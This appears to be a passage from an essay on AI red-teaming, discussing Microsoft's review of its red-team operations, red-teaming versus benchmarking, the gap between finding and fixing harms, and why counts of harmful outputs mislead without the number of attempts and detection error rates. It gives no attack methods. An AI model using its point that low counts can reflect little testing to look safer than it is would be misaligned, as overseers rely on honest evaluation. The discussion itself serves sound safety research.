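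Microsoft's review answers part of this criticism. By October 2024, its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a fixed set of tests. Red-teaming takes more human effort, but it can uncover harms that no benchmark yet covers. On this view, a loose definition is partly an advantage, because testers need the freedom to follow up unexpected results. The team also looks for harmful output that reaches users with no bad intentions, and considers this probably worse than the same output drawn out by an attacker.

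The review gives stronger evidence that red-teaming finds problems than that companies fix them. Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and other teams are responsible for the repairs. Only one of the review's five case studies, about a security flaw in a video-processing system, describes a repair. Feffer and colleagues' complaint about missing outcomes therefore still applies.

Publishing a single number wouldn't solve this. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) than in 10 million (0.005%). A count can also rise because a company has tested more widely or become better at detecting failures, and the coalition worries that rewarding the lowest count would discourage thorough testing.

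The coalition represents technology companies, which have an interest in readers not being alarmed by high counts. But its argument applies equally to low counts, since a company can report few failures because it hardly looked for them. The coalition says that missing context should limit what readers conclude from a result. A low count therefore gives outsiders very little reassurance if the company doesn't also publish the number of attempts, the state of the filters or the judge's error rates.
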